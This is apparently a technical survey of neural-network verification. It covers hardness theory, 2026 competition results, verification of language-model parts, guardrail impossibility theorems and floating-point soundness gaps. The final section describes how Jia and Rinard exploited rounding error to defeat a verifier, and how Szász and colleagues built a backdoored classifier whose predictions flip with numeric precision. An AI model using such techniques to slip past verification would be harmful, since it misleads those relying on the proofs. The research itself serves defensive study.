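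Any ReLU network has an equivalent lattice network, but the lattice network can be exponentially larger, so converting to one does not get around the hardness theorems. For example, the folding network with ten layers and 20 neurons has 1,024 linear pieces, each with its own formula, so a lattice network for the same function needs at least 1,024 linear functions. Each additional fold doubles that number.

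### Why verifiers still succeed

Sälzer and Lange's certificate also shows that the exponential running time comes from finding which neurons are on, because once that is known, only a linear program remains. If k neurons are undecided over the input set, verification takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs. A network with a million neurons therefore needs at most 1,024 on a set where only ten of them can change state. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex has to do much less splitting when many neurons keep the same state over the whole set.

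Smaller input sets leave fewer neurons undecided. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five inputs of one aircraft network. For three of them, Reluplex proved the property at every ball size. The table gives its times for two of these three:

| Largest change per input (ε) | Time for the third input | Time for the fifth input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 863 s | 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | 436 s | 4,344 s |
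| 0.05 | 99 s | 1,331 s |
| 0.025 | 53 s | 221 s |
| 0.01 | 1 s | 6 s |

Shrinking the ball tenfold on the same network made the proof for the fifth input about 2,400 times faster. The times in the two columns also differ by a factor of up to 17 at the same ball size, so network size and ball size alone do not determine how long a proof takes.

Verification can be fast even with many undecided neurons, so their number does not fully explain the running time. The digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in 3.5 seconds per picture had 121 undecided neurons on average, which allows 2¹²¹, or about 10³⁶, on/off patterns. The solver succeeded because its bounds discarded huge groups of these patterns. No theorem guarantees that bounds will do this for trained networks, and the hardness results imply that for some networks they cannot.

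Verifiers can also avoid exponential running time by giving up completeness. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs branch and bound, which takes exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one can use a relaxation that takes polynomial time. Interval bounds are one such relaxation. No hardness theorem rules this out, because the verifier may answer "unknown".

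The theorems do limit how good the bounds of a fast, sound verifier can be. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum to within a constant factor is NP-hard, whatever the factor. Soltanalian's clause networks give a more concrete limit. If every choice of truth values breaks at least a tenth of a formula's clauses, the network's output stays below one third of the number of clauses, with 10% to spare. A fast, sound verifier that could always prove that the output stays below this limit would distinguish these formulas from those with a solution, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast, sound verifier must therefore answer "unknown" on some of these networks, so that answer does not mean that a property is close to failing.

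## How large a network and input set can be analysed today?

As of late 2026, verifiers can settle nearly all the standard test problems in which a network has at most six free inputs, and some of these networks have millions of weights. Verifiers can also prove local robustness for image classifiers with a few million weights, but only for small changes to the image, and not for every image. The main evidence comes from the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, in which the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,618 problems.

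### Rules and overall results

Ladner and colleagues, who organised the competition, define an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, such as an image classifier, a perturbation ball around one picture and a limit of 100 seconds. A benchmark is a group of related instances. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, so its proposer can choose many short instances or a few long ones. The 186 aircraft instances had 116 seconds each, while the 18 instances on the large image classifier VGG-16 had an average of 20 minutes each.

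Teams chose from rented machines that cost the same, and the top eight tools all used one with a single GPU that had 24 gigabytes of memory. A correct answer earned the same points regardless of speed, and a timeout or "unknown" earned none. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scored 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counted as much as the largest, which had 1,080.

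The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The table shows the four best tools and one deliberately simple one.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
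| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branch and bound. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the proofs in this competition needed more than a single bound on the whole input set.

These percentages would not carry over to an arbitrary network, because they depend on the problems chosen. Some proposers made their benchmarks harder by leaving out images that plain CROWN could already verify, while others made theirs easier by using networks trained with verification in mind.

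### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded" because they built it mainly by instructing an AI tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, over two months. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes in the style of α-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that the developers think may be new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances, while nnenum, an older tool from the same university, solved 1,378 but ran without a GPU.

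The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the main track. It left problems unsolved in mostly the same benchmarks as α,β-CROWN, which suggests that these problems are hard for current methods and that better programming alone would not solve many of them.

### Solved and unsolved problems

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks. A ResNet is an image classifier with connections that skip over some layers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

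| Task | Weights | Free inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| ResNets, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
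| ResNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The control problems cover every state in which the system may operate, whereas each image problem covers only a small region around one picture. The 200-class ResNet works on 64 × 64 pixel photographs, and its 9,408 free values match a 56 × 56 crop.

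α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 instances across the main track, 206 of which involve image-processing networks with at least 784 free inputs. On the six benchmarks where every network has at most six free inputs, it solved 390 of 391 instances.

A problem grows with the size of the network, the number of inputs that may vary, and how far each may move. These factors matter mostly because they increase the number of undecided neurons. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that more neurons become undecided, without changing its function. The two leading tools solved all 120 instances, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

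### Network size

A network with many weights can be easy to verify. The largest lattice networks in the competition have up to 67 million weights, though many are zero, and α,β-CROWN completed each proof on them in less than eight seconds. These proofs cover a wide range of both inputs, since the input set is a square with sides of length 4.

Small networks can be hard to analyse. Ladner and colleagues list only 275 weights for a benchmark that requires a proof that a network controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The controller has six inputs, which describe the drone's state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but no other tool proved any of the 68 true properties.

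VGG-16 is the largest classifier in the competition. In 2016, the tool DLV could search only part of its behaviour. The competition's 18 properties for VGG-16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each, but the other three took 17 to 19 minutes, close to the time limit. Vibecheck proved one of those three, and no other tool proved any of them. The network's weights are the same each time, so the difference in difficulty must come from the picture and the allowed changes. The benchmark's description does not give the size of the change to each colour value, so these proofs do not show that VGG-16 is robust to changes of, say, 1/255.

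The type of calculation in the network also matters. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, but they multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a weighted sum. To make them easier to analyse, the benchmark uses only two or three layers and replaces layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. These transformers classify only about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

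Even for these small models, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of 200 pictures when each colour value could change by up to 1/255. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, taking about a second each. But ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark contains few, if any, counterexamples that could expose a false proof, so ACT's 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

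No tool proved the required property for any of the 45 problems on a set of traffic sign classifiers. The classifiers' activation function is the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a neuron's summed input can flip its output. The problems allow changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them and left nine undecided.

### The number of free inputs

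A first-layer neuron's sum can change by at most ε times the total absolute weight on its free inputs. Suppose a neuron reads 784 pixels, all its weights are 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1. Its sum can change by up to 3.92 in either direction if every pixel is free, but by only 0.015 if three are. If the sum is 1 for the original picture, the neuron is undecided when all pixels are free and stays on when only three are.

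When a network has few inputs, the verifier can split the input set instead of neurons. Current verifiers still offer this option, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026).

Engineers can sometimes describe a useful set of pictures with a few numbers. One competition benchmark joins an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated picture. The generator has five inputs, one for the intended distance and four for variations in the scene. The property to prove is that the estimated distance stays close to the intended one. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances, on networks with up to 68 million weights. Another benchmark uses a generator that tilts handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 of its instances. These proofs cover changes that matter in practice, but only for pictures the generator can produce.

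A large number of free inputs is much less of an obstacle when the property is false, because one bad input is enough to disprove it. One aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million free inputs, the most in the competition. Four tools solved all six of its instances, and the answer was "violated" each time.

The competition also included networks that encode logic formulas, like those used in the hardness proofs. The 100 formulas had up to 100 variables, and four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all of them within the time limits. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern how solving time grows with problem size.

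Sometimes an attacker may change any pixels, but only a few. A verifier then has to cover every choice of pixels, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five from a 784-pixel picture. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch and bound to these choices, trying to prove many safe together before it examines complete ones. The earlier tool CoVerD always starts with complete choices and has to bound many more cases. Experiments with *FocusBranch* went up to six changed pixels.

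### The width of the allowed change

In one benchmark, a network classifies the object seen by a camera moving in a room, and all 5,376 colour values may change with the movement. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances, but the movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, are much smaller than the usual shaking of a robot's camera.

Proofs for larger changes to the input usually depend on certified training. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with recent certified-training methods. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proved robust. Adding the undecided pictures gives the highest value a perfect verifier could have found.

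| Pictures and ε | Network | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
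| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The wide networks have more neurons in each layer. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network is more accurate on unchanged pictures but has a lower certified accuracy. It may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left 1,433 of its pictures undecided, more than twice as many as for the standard network.

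The networks trained for the larger change of 8/255 have far fewer undecided pictures than those trained for 2/255, likely because training for a larger change pushes a network towards functions that are easier to bound. It also lowers accuracy on unchanged pictures from about 84% to 57%.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ended without an answer. α,β-CROWN spent 1,000 seconds on each of these, almost 35 days of computing time in total. The competition included 60 problems drawn from these networks, 18 of them from the undecided checks. Of the 60, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33.

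Testing gives much higher accuracy figures than proof. RobustBench's top network scored 73.71% under attack at ε = 8/255, about twice the best certified accuracy in the table for that ε. The two figures come from different networks, and part of the gap may be robustness that current verifiers cannot prove.

### Progress since 2017

Progress is clearest on the aircraft networks because they have been a standard test since 2017. Reluplex needed about ten days for its problems and never finished the hardest property on four of the 45 networks. In 2026, PyRAT proved that property for all 45, taking one to three seconds each, not counting start-up time. Three tools solved all 186 aircraft problems in the competition, where the time limits add up to six hours.

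Faster hardware explains only part of this gain. The verifier nnenum ran on ordinary processors and proved all 139 true aircraft properties, each within the 116-second limit.

Progress from one year to the next is harder to measure because the tools and benchmarks change. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 ranking had seven tools and the main track had 16 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both times, as it had every year since 2021. NeuralSAT and PyRAT, second and third in 2025, finished behind Vibecheck in 2026.

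The two years' total scores are not comparable because the problems changed. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Some existing benchmarks have become too easy for this. For example, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers.

### Verification on several GPUs

Verifiers can use extra GPUs to work on more pieces of a problem at once or to hold a larger network in memory. Branch and bound produces pieces that are easy to divide among GPUs, because the verifier can bound each one separately. *FocusBranch* splits its work across four GPUs this way.

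Extra hardware allows only a few more rounds of splitting. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the search tree grows exponentially as the verifier splits neurons. If each round doubles the number of pieces, 1,024 GPUs can complete only ten more rounds than one GPU in the same time.

Memory limits the size of the network. Standard versions of CROWN and α-CROWN keep all the weights and the matrices that describe the linear bounds on one GPU. The weights of a single layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two methods, both originally used to train large models, for dividing this memory load between two GPUs.

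Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the bound matrices across GPUs. On a network with that large layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to avoid constant communication between the GPUs, the program replaces some of CROWN's intermediate ranges with looser interval bounds. The results matched those from one GPU almost exactly on a small two-layer network, but on a six-layer one the output bounds were off by up to 792. They were still valid, but far too loose to be useful.

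Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs. Each GPU collects a layer's complete weights before that layer's calculation and deletes them afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. On wide networks, this reduced the memory in use before the calculation by 80% to 90% and the peak by 34% to 39%. The researchers also used it to complete a proof for the larger of the two 100-class ResNets.

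Early tests suggested that this method used 27 times less memory during branch and bound, but the comparison was unfair because the two versions processed different numbers of pieces. The researchers corrected it by making both do the same work.

In complete verification, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for individual neurons, rather than to the weights, and neither method divides these slopes between GPUs.

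## What changes when the inputs are text?

A language model reads a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible strings of a given length is finite, though there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens. If the model always picks the most likely next token, the string determines its answer, so a tester can make the same kind of claim about the model as about an image classifier. The hard part with text is stating which strings the claim covers.

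### No small changes

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but a token can only be replaced by another token. The model identifies each token by its place in a list, and tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. Counting changed words does not give a useful distance either. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is unsafe for children" differ by one word and contradict each other, while "Kids can take this medicine" means almost the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it. A ball of all sentences within one changed word of the first would include the contradiction and leave out the paraphrase.

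A tester would usually prefer to cover all prompts with the same meaning, but nobody has an exact test for which prompts those are. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) instead requires two finite lists of edits as part of the stated claim. One list contains edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms, a change from active to passive voice, and harmless typing errors. The other contains edits that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. The proof covers the listed texts, but a person still has to judge whether the lists are good.

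Even a list of synonyms for one word depends on the sentence. WordNet, a database of English words, gives eight senses of "culture", and a synonym for one sense is wrong for the others. *S-GBT* (2026) builds its lists automatically. A model represents each word as a vector, and the list for a word contains the words with the nearest vectors. But words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so their vectors can be close too.

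If each word has a list of allowed choices, the input set contains every combination of them. A 20-word sentence with five choices per word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, variants. Checking them all at a million runs a second would take about three years, and large language models run far slower than that.

### Enclosing words in a shape

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. The input is then a point in a continuous space, so a verifier can use the same methods as for pictures. The tester encloses the embeddings of all the allowed variants in a shape and uses the verifier to try to prove the property for the whole shape.

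Suppose three synonyms have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them is a square. Their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them, is a triangle with half the area. An unrelated word at (0.2, 0.8) lies in the square but outside the triangle. The point (0.6, 0.3) lies in both shapes, but no word has that embedding.

If the verifier proves the property for the shape, the property holds for every listed variant. If it finds a counterexample, that point may not correspond to any text, and the property could still hold for every variant. Even a verifier that is complete for the shape may therefore not determine whether the property holds for the sentences.

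The shape also leaves out every text that nobody listed. A method that gives each token its own shape keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it cannot cover a paraphrase with an extra word or a synonym that the model splits into two tokens.

The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition encloses whole sentences instead of single words. Each sentence becomes one point in a 30-dimensional embedding space, and a small classifier must give the same answer throughout a box that encloses a set of these points. Koller and colleagues tested their shrinking method on these classifiers. A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners, whereas the convex hull of ten sentences has at most nine dimensions and therefore no volume in that space. Almost all of the box is far from the sentences that define it.

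The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the program that turns a sentence into those numbers. To find out whether the guarantee covers a new paraphrase, someone has to run that program and check whether the result lies in the box. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such shapes and the meanings they are supposed to represent.

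*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* shows how to measure part of this gap. For a given text, it compares the farthest that any listed meaning-preserving edit moves the embedding with the least that any meaning-changing edit moves it. If the meaning-preserving edit moves it farther, every ball around the original embedding that contains all the paraphrases also contains a text with a different meaning.

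### When a list is easier than a box

Replacing a list with a continuous shape can make the problem harder. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows this for a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. For the current word, the head scores each word it can attend to, then averages a value from each of these words, with weights proportional to e raised to the score.

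Suppose the current word is fixed and two of the other words have two candidates each. To test whether the average can reach 2.1, we subtract 2.1 from each candidate's value and multiply the result by that candidate's weight.

| Word | Candidate | Weight | Value | Weight × (value − 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| First | B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Second | A | 2 | 1 | −2.2 |
| Second | B | 1 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
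| Third | only one | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |

The average can reach 2.1 exactly when some choice makes the last column add up to at least zero. Each word affects only its own term, so the best choice uses the largest number for each word. These numbers are 2.7, −1.6 and −1.1, which add up to zero, so 2.1 is the highest possible average. The program evaluates each candidate once, so the 20-word sentence requires evaluating 100 candidates instead of 95 trillion variants. If the current word also has five candidates, the program repeats the calculation for each of them.

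The same problem is NP-hard with boxes instead of lists as soon as the current word and one other word can both vary. The score is then a product of two changing vectors, and Ataei encodes a hard graph problem in that product. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range when the scores can vary by a moderate amount.

The exact method for lists works for one head that reads the words directly. Later layers receive vectors that depend on several words, so each position no longer has its own list of candidates. For continuous sets, Ataei gives a relaxation whose error shrinks with the square of the set's radius. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the relaxation's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

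### Verifying parts of a language model

Verifiers have handled synonym substitution in language models for specific tasks. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) applied them to gender bias and the detection of toxic text. Verifiers still cannot handle whole general-purpose models, because the bounds become too loose over many layers.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify one layer at a time. They study sparse autoencoders, small networks that interpretability researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as short lists of active features, each with a readable label. The autoencoder reconstructs the original vector from those features. If the reconstruction is poor, the labels may not describe what the model is computing. Ladner and Althoff ask how large the reconstruction error can become, in any coordinate,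 when someone rephrases the input sentence.

In principle, researchers form the convex hull of the vectors for each token's synonyms and pass the resulting set through the model. Verifiers cannot yet do that for a full model, so the experiments instead run the model on a collection of paraphrases, record the vectors at a given layer, and draw the smallest box around them. The proof covers everything in that box, but it does not show that the box contains the vector of every possible combination of synonyms.

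For each sentence, a program searches for the smallest error limit the verifier can prove, and an attack searches for the largest error that occurs in the box. The true worst case lies between the two. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved limit was below 1, about as much as paraphrasing changed the model's own vectors. Both numbers rose in later layers, so the reconstruction itself gets worse there, and loose bounds cannot fully explain the higher proved limits.

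The table gives the median results for layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model from Meta. Its autoencoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest. A feature is undecided if it could be among those 32 for some vectors in the box and not for others.

| Paraphrases | Largest error found | Proved limit | Undecided features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
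| All earlier content words replaced | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Sentence rewritten by another model | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

With the rewritten sentences, nearly every feature is undecided and the proved limit is ten times the largest error found.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep its error small over the whole box, which lowered the proved limit by about 90%. The number of active features on ordinary text fell from 74 to 14. The median limit was still about 50, although the input vectors typically vary by only 0.69 in either direction, and for a quarter of the test sentences the limit was above 870. In a separate test with much smaller boxes of radius 0.01, the same kind of training raised the median limit from 11 to 30.

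The retrained autoencoder still did not give stable explanations. The verifier could guarantee only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features a place in the top 20 throughout the box. GPT-2 itself is part of the cause, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

Ladner and Althoff propose covering a whole model by choosing a box for each block of layers and proving that every output of one block falls inside the box chosen for the next. Together, these proofs would cover the model from the synonyms to the final layer. The boxes in their experiments are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6, and larger boxes make the bounds looser.

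*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves claims about attention in GPT-2 small, such as that a head gives its highest weight to the same word throughout a perturbation ball of radius ε around the embeddings. Earlier researchers had found that heads 1 and 10 in the first layer attend to repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the proof at ε = 0.0005 succeeded for head 10 on every sentence but for head 1 on only one. At ε = 0.001 it still succeeded for head 10 on 95% of the sentences, and at ε = 0.002 it failed for both heads.

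Ordinary runs of the model would not have shown how much the two heads differ in stability. But a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is, by the researchers' calibration, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different token. A ball of this size contains no text except the original sentence, so these results describe how the heads respond to changes that no user can make by typing.

For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace part of the network with a linear approximation, estimate its error from samples, and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Nothing guarantees that this factor is large enough, and DeepGO's estimated Lipschitz constants had the same weakness. An attack found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof. Computing time also rises quickly with network size. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the method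 took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while the attack found no counterexample in 90.9%.

### Describing the inputs with a grammar

A tester can also describe a set of strings by rules. Take the template "Book a flight from Paris to Rome on 3 May", where "flight" can become "train", each city can be any of 50, and the date can be any day of the year. The template covers 2 × 50 × 50 × 365 = 1,825,000 prompts. A server that processes 1,000 prompts a second could run them all in about half an hour, and the results would prove whether the network behaves correctly on every prompt in the template.

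Richer rules, such as finite automata, can describe infinitely many strings. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a string one token at a time. It accepts the string if it finishes in a designated accepting state, and the strings it accepts form a regular language. A loop lets part of a string repeat any number of times, so an automaton can accept lists of cities of any length.

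Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that verification of language models is tractable only for input sets with this kind of description. They state that if the set is all strings up to some length, a sound verifier that can only run the model needs, in the worst case, a number of runs proportional to the size of the set. This is the argument about a single bad input among N, applied to text. The bound does not apply to verifiers that read the weights.

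If the model were also a finite automaton, a program could pair its states with those of the grammar. A grammar with ten states and a model with 1,000 would give 10,000 pairs, and the program could cover infinitely many strings at once by checking whether any forbidden pair is reachable.

Transformers are not finite automata, so Agarwal and colleagues approximate a transformer that has a single attention layer with a weighted automaton, which assigns each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. They first rewrite the attention layer's weighted average as two running totals, one for the weighted values and one for the weights. They then fit the automaton to a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length.

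With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, the table has about 10²⁰ entries, as many as there are four-token strings. Building it would take at least as much work as the exhaustive check it is meant to replace, so the method needs a small vocabulary or a way to fill in only part of the table.

Some questions are hard even for weighted automata. Azaria Paz showed in the 1970s that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton with probabilities as weights, whether some string scores above a given threshold. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of an automaton, but the two can be close on average and still differ completely on a single string.

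### The guardrail theorem

In May 2026 the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which requests an AI system refuses. Trying to prove a safety claim about text would be pointless if this result meant that every such claim must have an exception.

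Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes at first that prompts can have any length. He proves that a policy then forbids infinitely many of them, since every forbidden prompt has longer versions that are also forbidden. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only valid proofs. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

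1. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so some forbidden prompts are not the output of any such program.
2. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of this fact for some forbidden prompt x.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a case, and then outputs x.
4. This program has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
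5. A program shorter than n bits has now produced x, which contradicts the proof. The checker can therefore never accept one.

The true statement that the checker cannot prove is "no program of n bits or fewer outputs x". This does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because a guardrail can decide whether to block x without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For example, a policy could forbid every prompt containing a certain word. The theorem applies because the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, yet a filter that scans for the word enforces it without error.

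A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of the two cases its proof considers, short programs produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement about x is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as confirming the theorem. The maximum length also makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, although nobody could write it out.

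*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when a perfect guard exists for a language model that can produce every finite string. Such a guard, a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs.

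A ban on certain phrases is decidable. A ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, because a guard that enforced it exactly could solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Someone could take any program, add a harmful action at the end, and ask the guard whether to block the result. (The original program must not perform the harmful action itself.)

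Amer and colleagues also describe the limits of their theorem. A guard can block every forbidden output if it may also block some permitted ones, which is the same trade-off that a sound but incomplete verifier makes. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for guards in ordinary use. It does not apply to outputs of limited length, for which an exact guard always exists in principle, and it does not rule out proofs of particular properties.

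Neither paper conflicts with a proof over a restricted input set, because the undecidability results are about a single procedure that must handle every program or every statement correctly. The claim that a classifier gives the same answer for all 95 trillion variants of a sentence is about one fixed network and a finite list, so enough runs would settle it. Some questions about infinite sets can also be settled, as Reluplex does for boxes that contain infinitely many points.

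Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that break their systems, update the guardrails, and plan for quick recovery. The advice is sensible, but its support comes from the long record of successful attacks, which the paper also cites, not from the theorem.

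## What does a proof over an input set leave open?

A proof can cover every input in a set and still give less protection than it seems to. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The verifier may contain a bug. The input set may leave out most of the inputs the network will receive, and the proven property may not match what people need from the larger system.

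### Rounded numbers

Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32 bits, with 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, fits exactly, but the next one that fits is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. The answer is 1 with 64 bits, or with 32 bits if the computer does the subtraction first.

Rounding rarely matters when a property holds with a comfortable margin, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. In exact arithmetic, the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 2 on the square, so errors of this size cannot push it above 2.5. The property y ≤ 2 also holds in exact arithmetic, but with no margin, so proving it does not guarantee that the output a computer returns will be at most 2.

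Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs with this little room. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, in three steps:

1. They dimmed a picture until the verifier could only just prove robustness around it.
2. They used the verifier to find the picture in the perturbation ball with the smallest margin.
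3. They changed that picture's pixels at random by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, ran the real network each time, and kept the changes that lowered the margin.

In one study, researchers tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs with each of five standard ways of computing a network's convolutional layers, 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled out such an error. Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

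The gap was small in these ordinary networks. The largest margin the attack overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, and Jia and Rinard had to dim each picture to a precise brightness to get a margin that small. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones.

Jia and Rinard argue that demanding a slightly larger margin does not solve the problem, because whoever supplies the network can make its rounding errors as large as they like. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity did this with a digit classifier. They added neurons that compute sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and connected them to a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes the predicted class.

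One of their networks classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly with 32-bit numbers and 0.11% with 64-bit numbers. Another network's output depended on the order of additions, which can vary with how many pictures the computer processes together. On one GPU set-up, its accuracy was 0.11% with one picture at a time and 98.11% with ten at a time.

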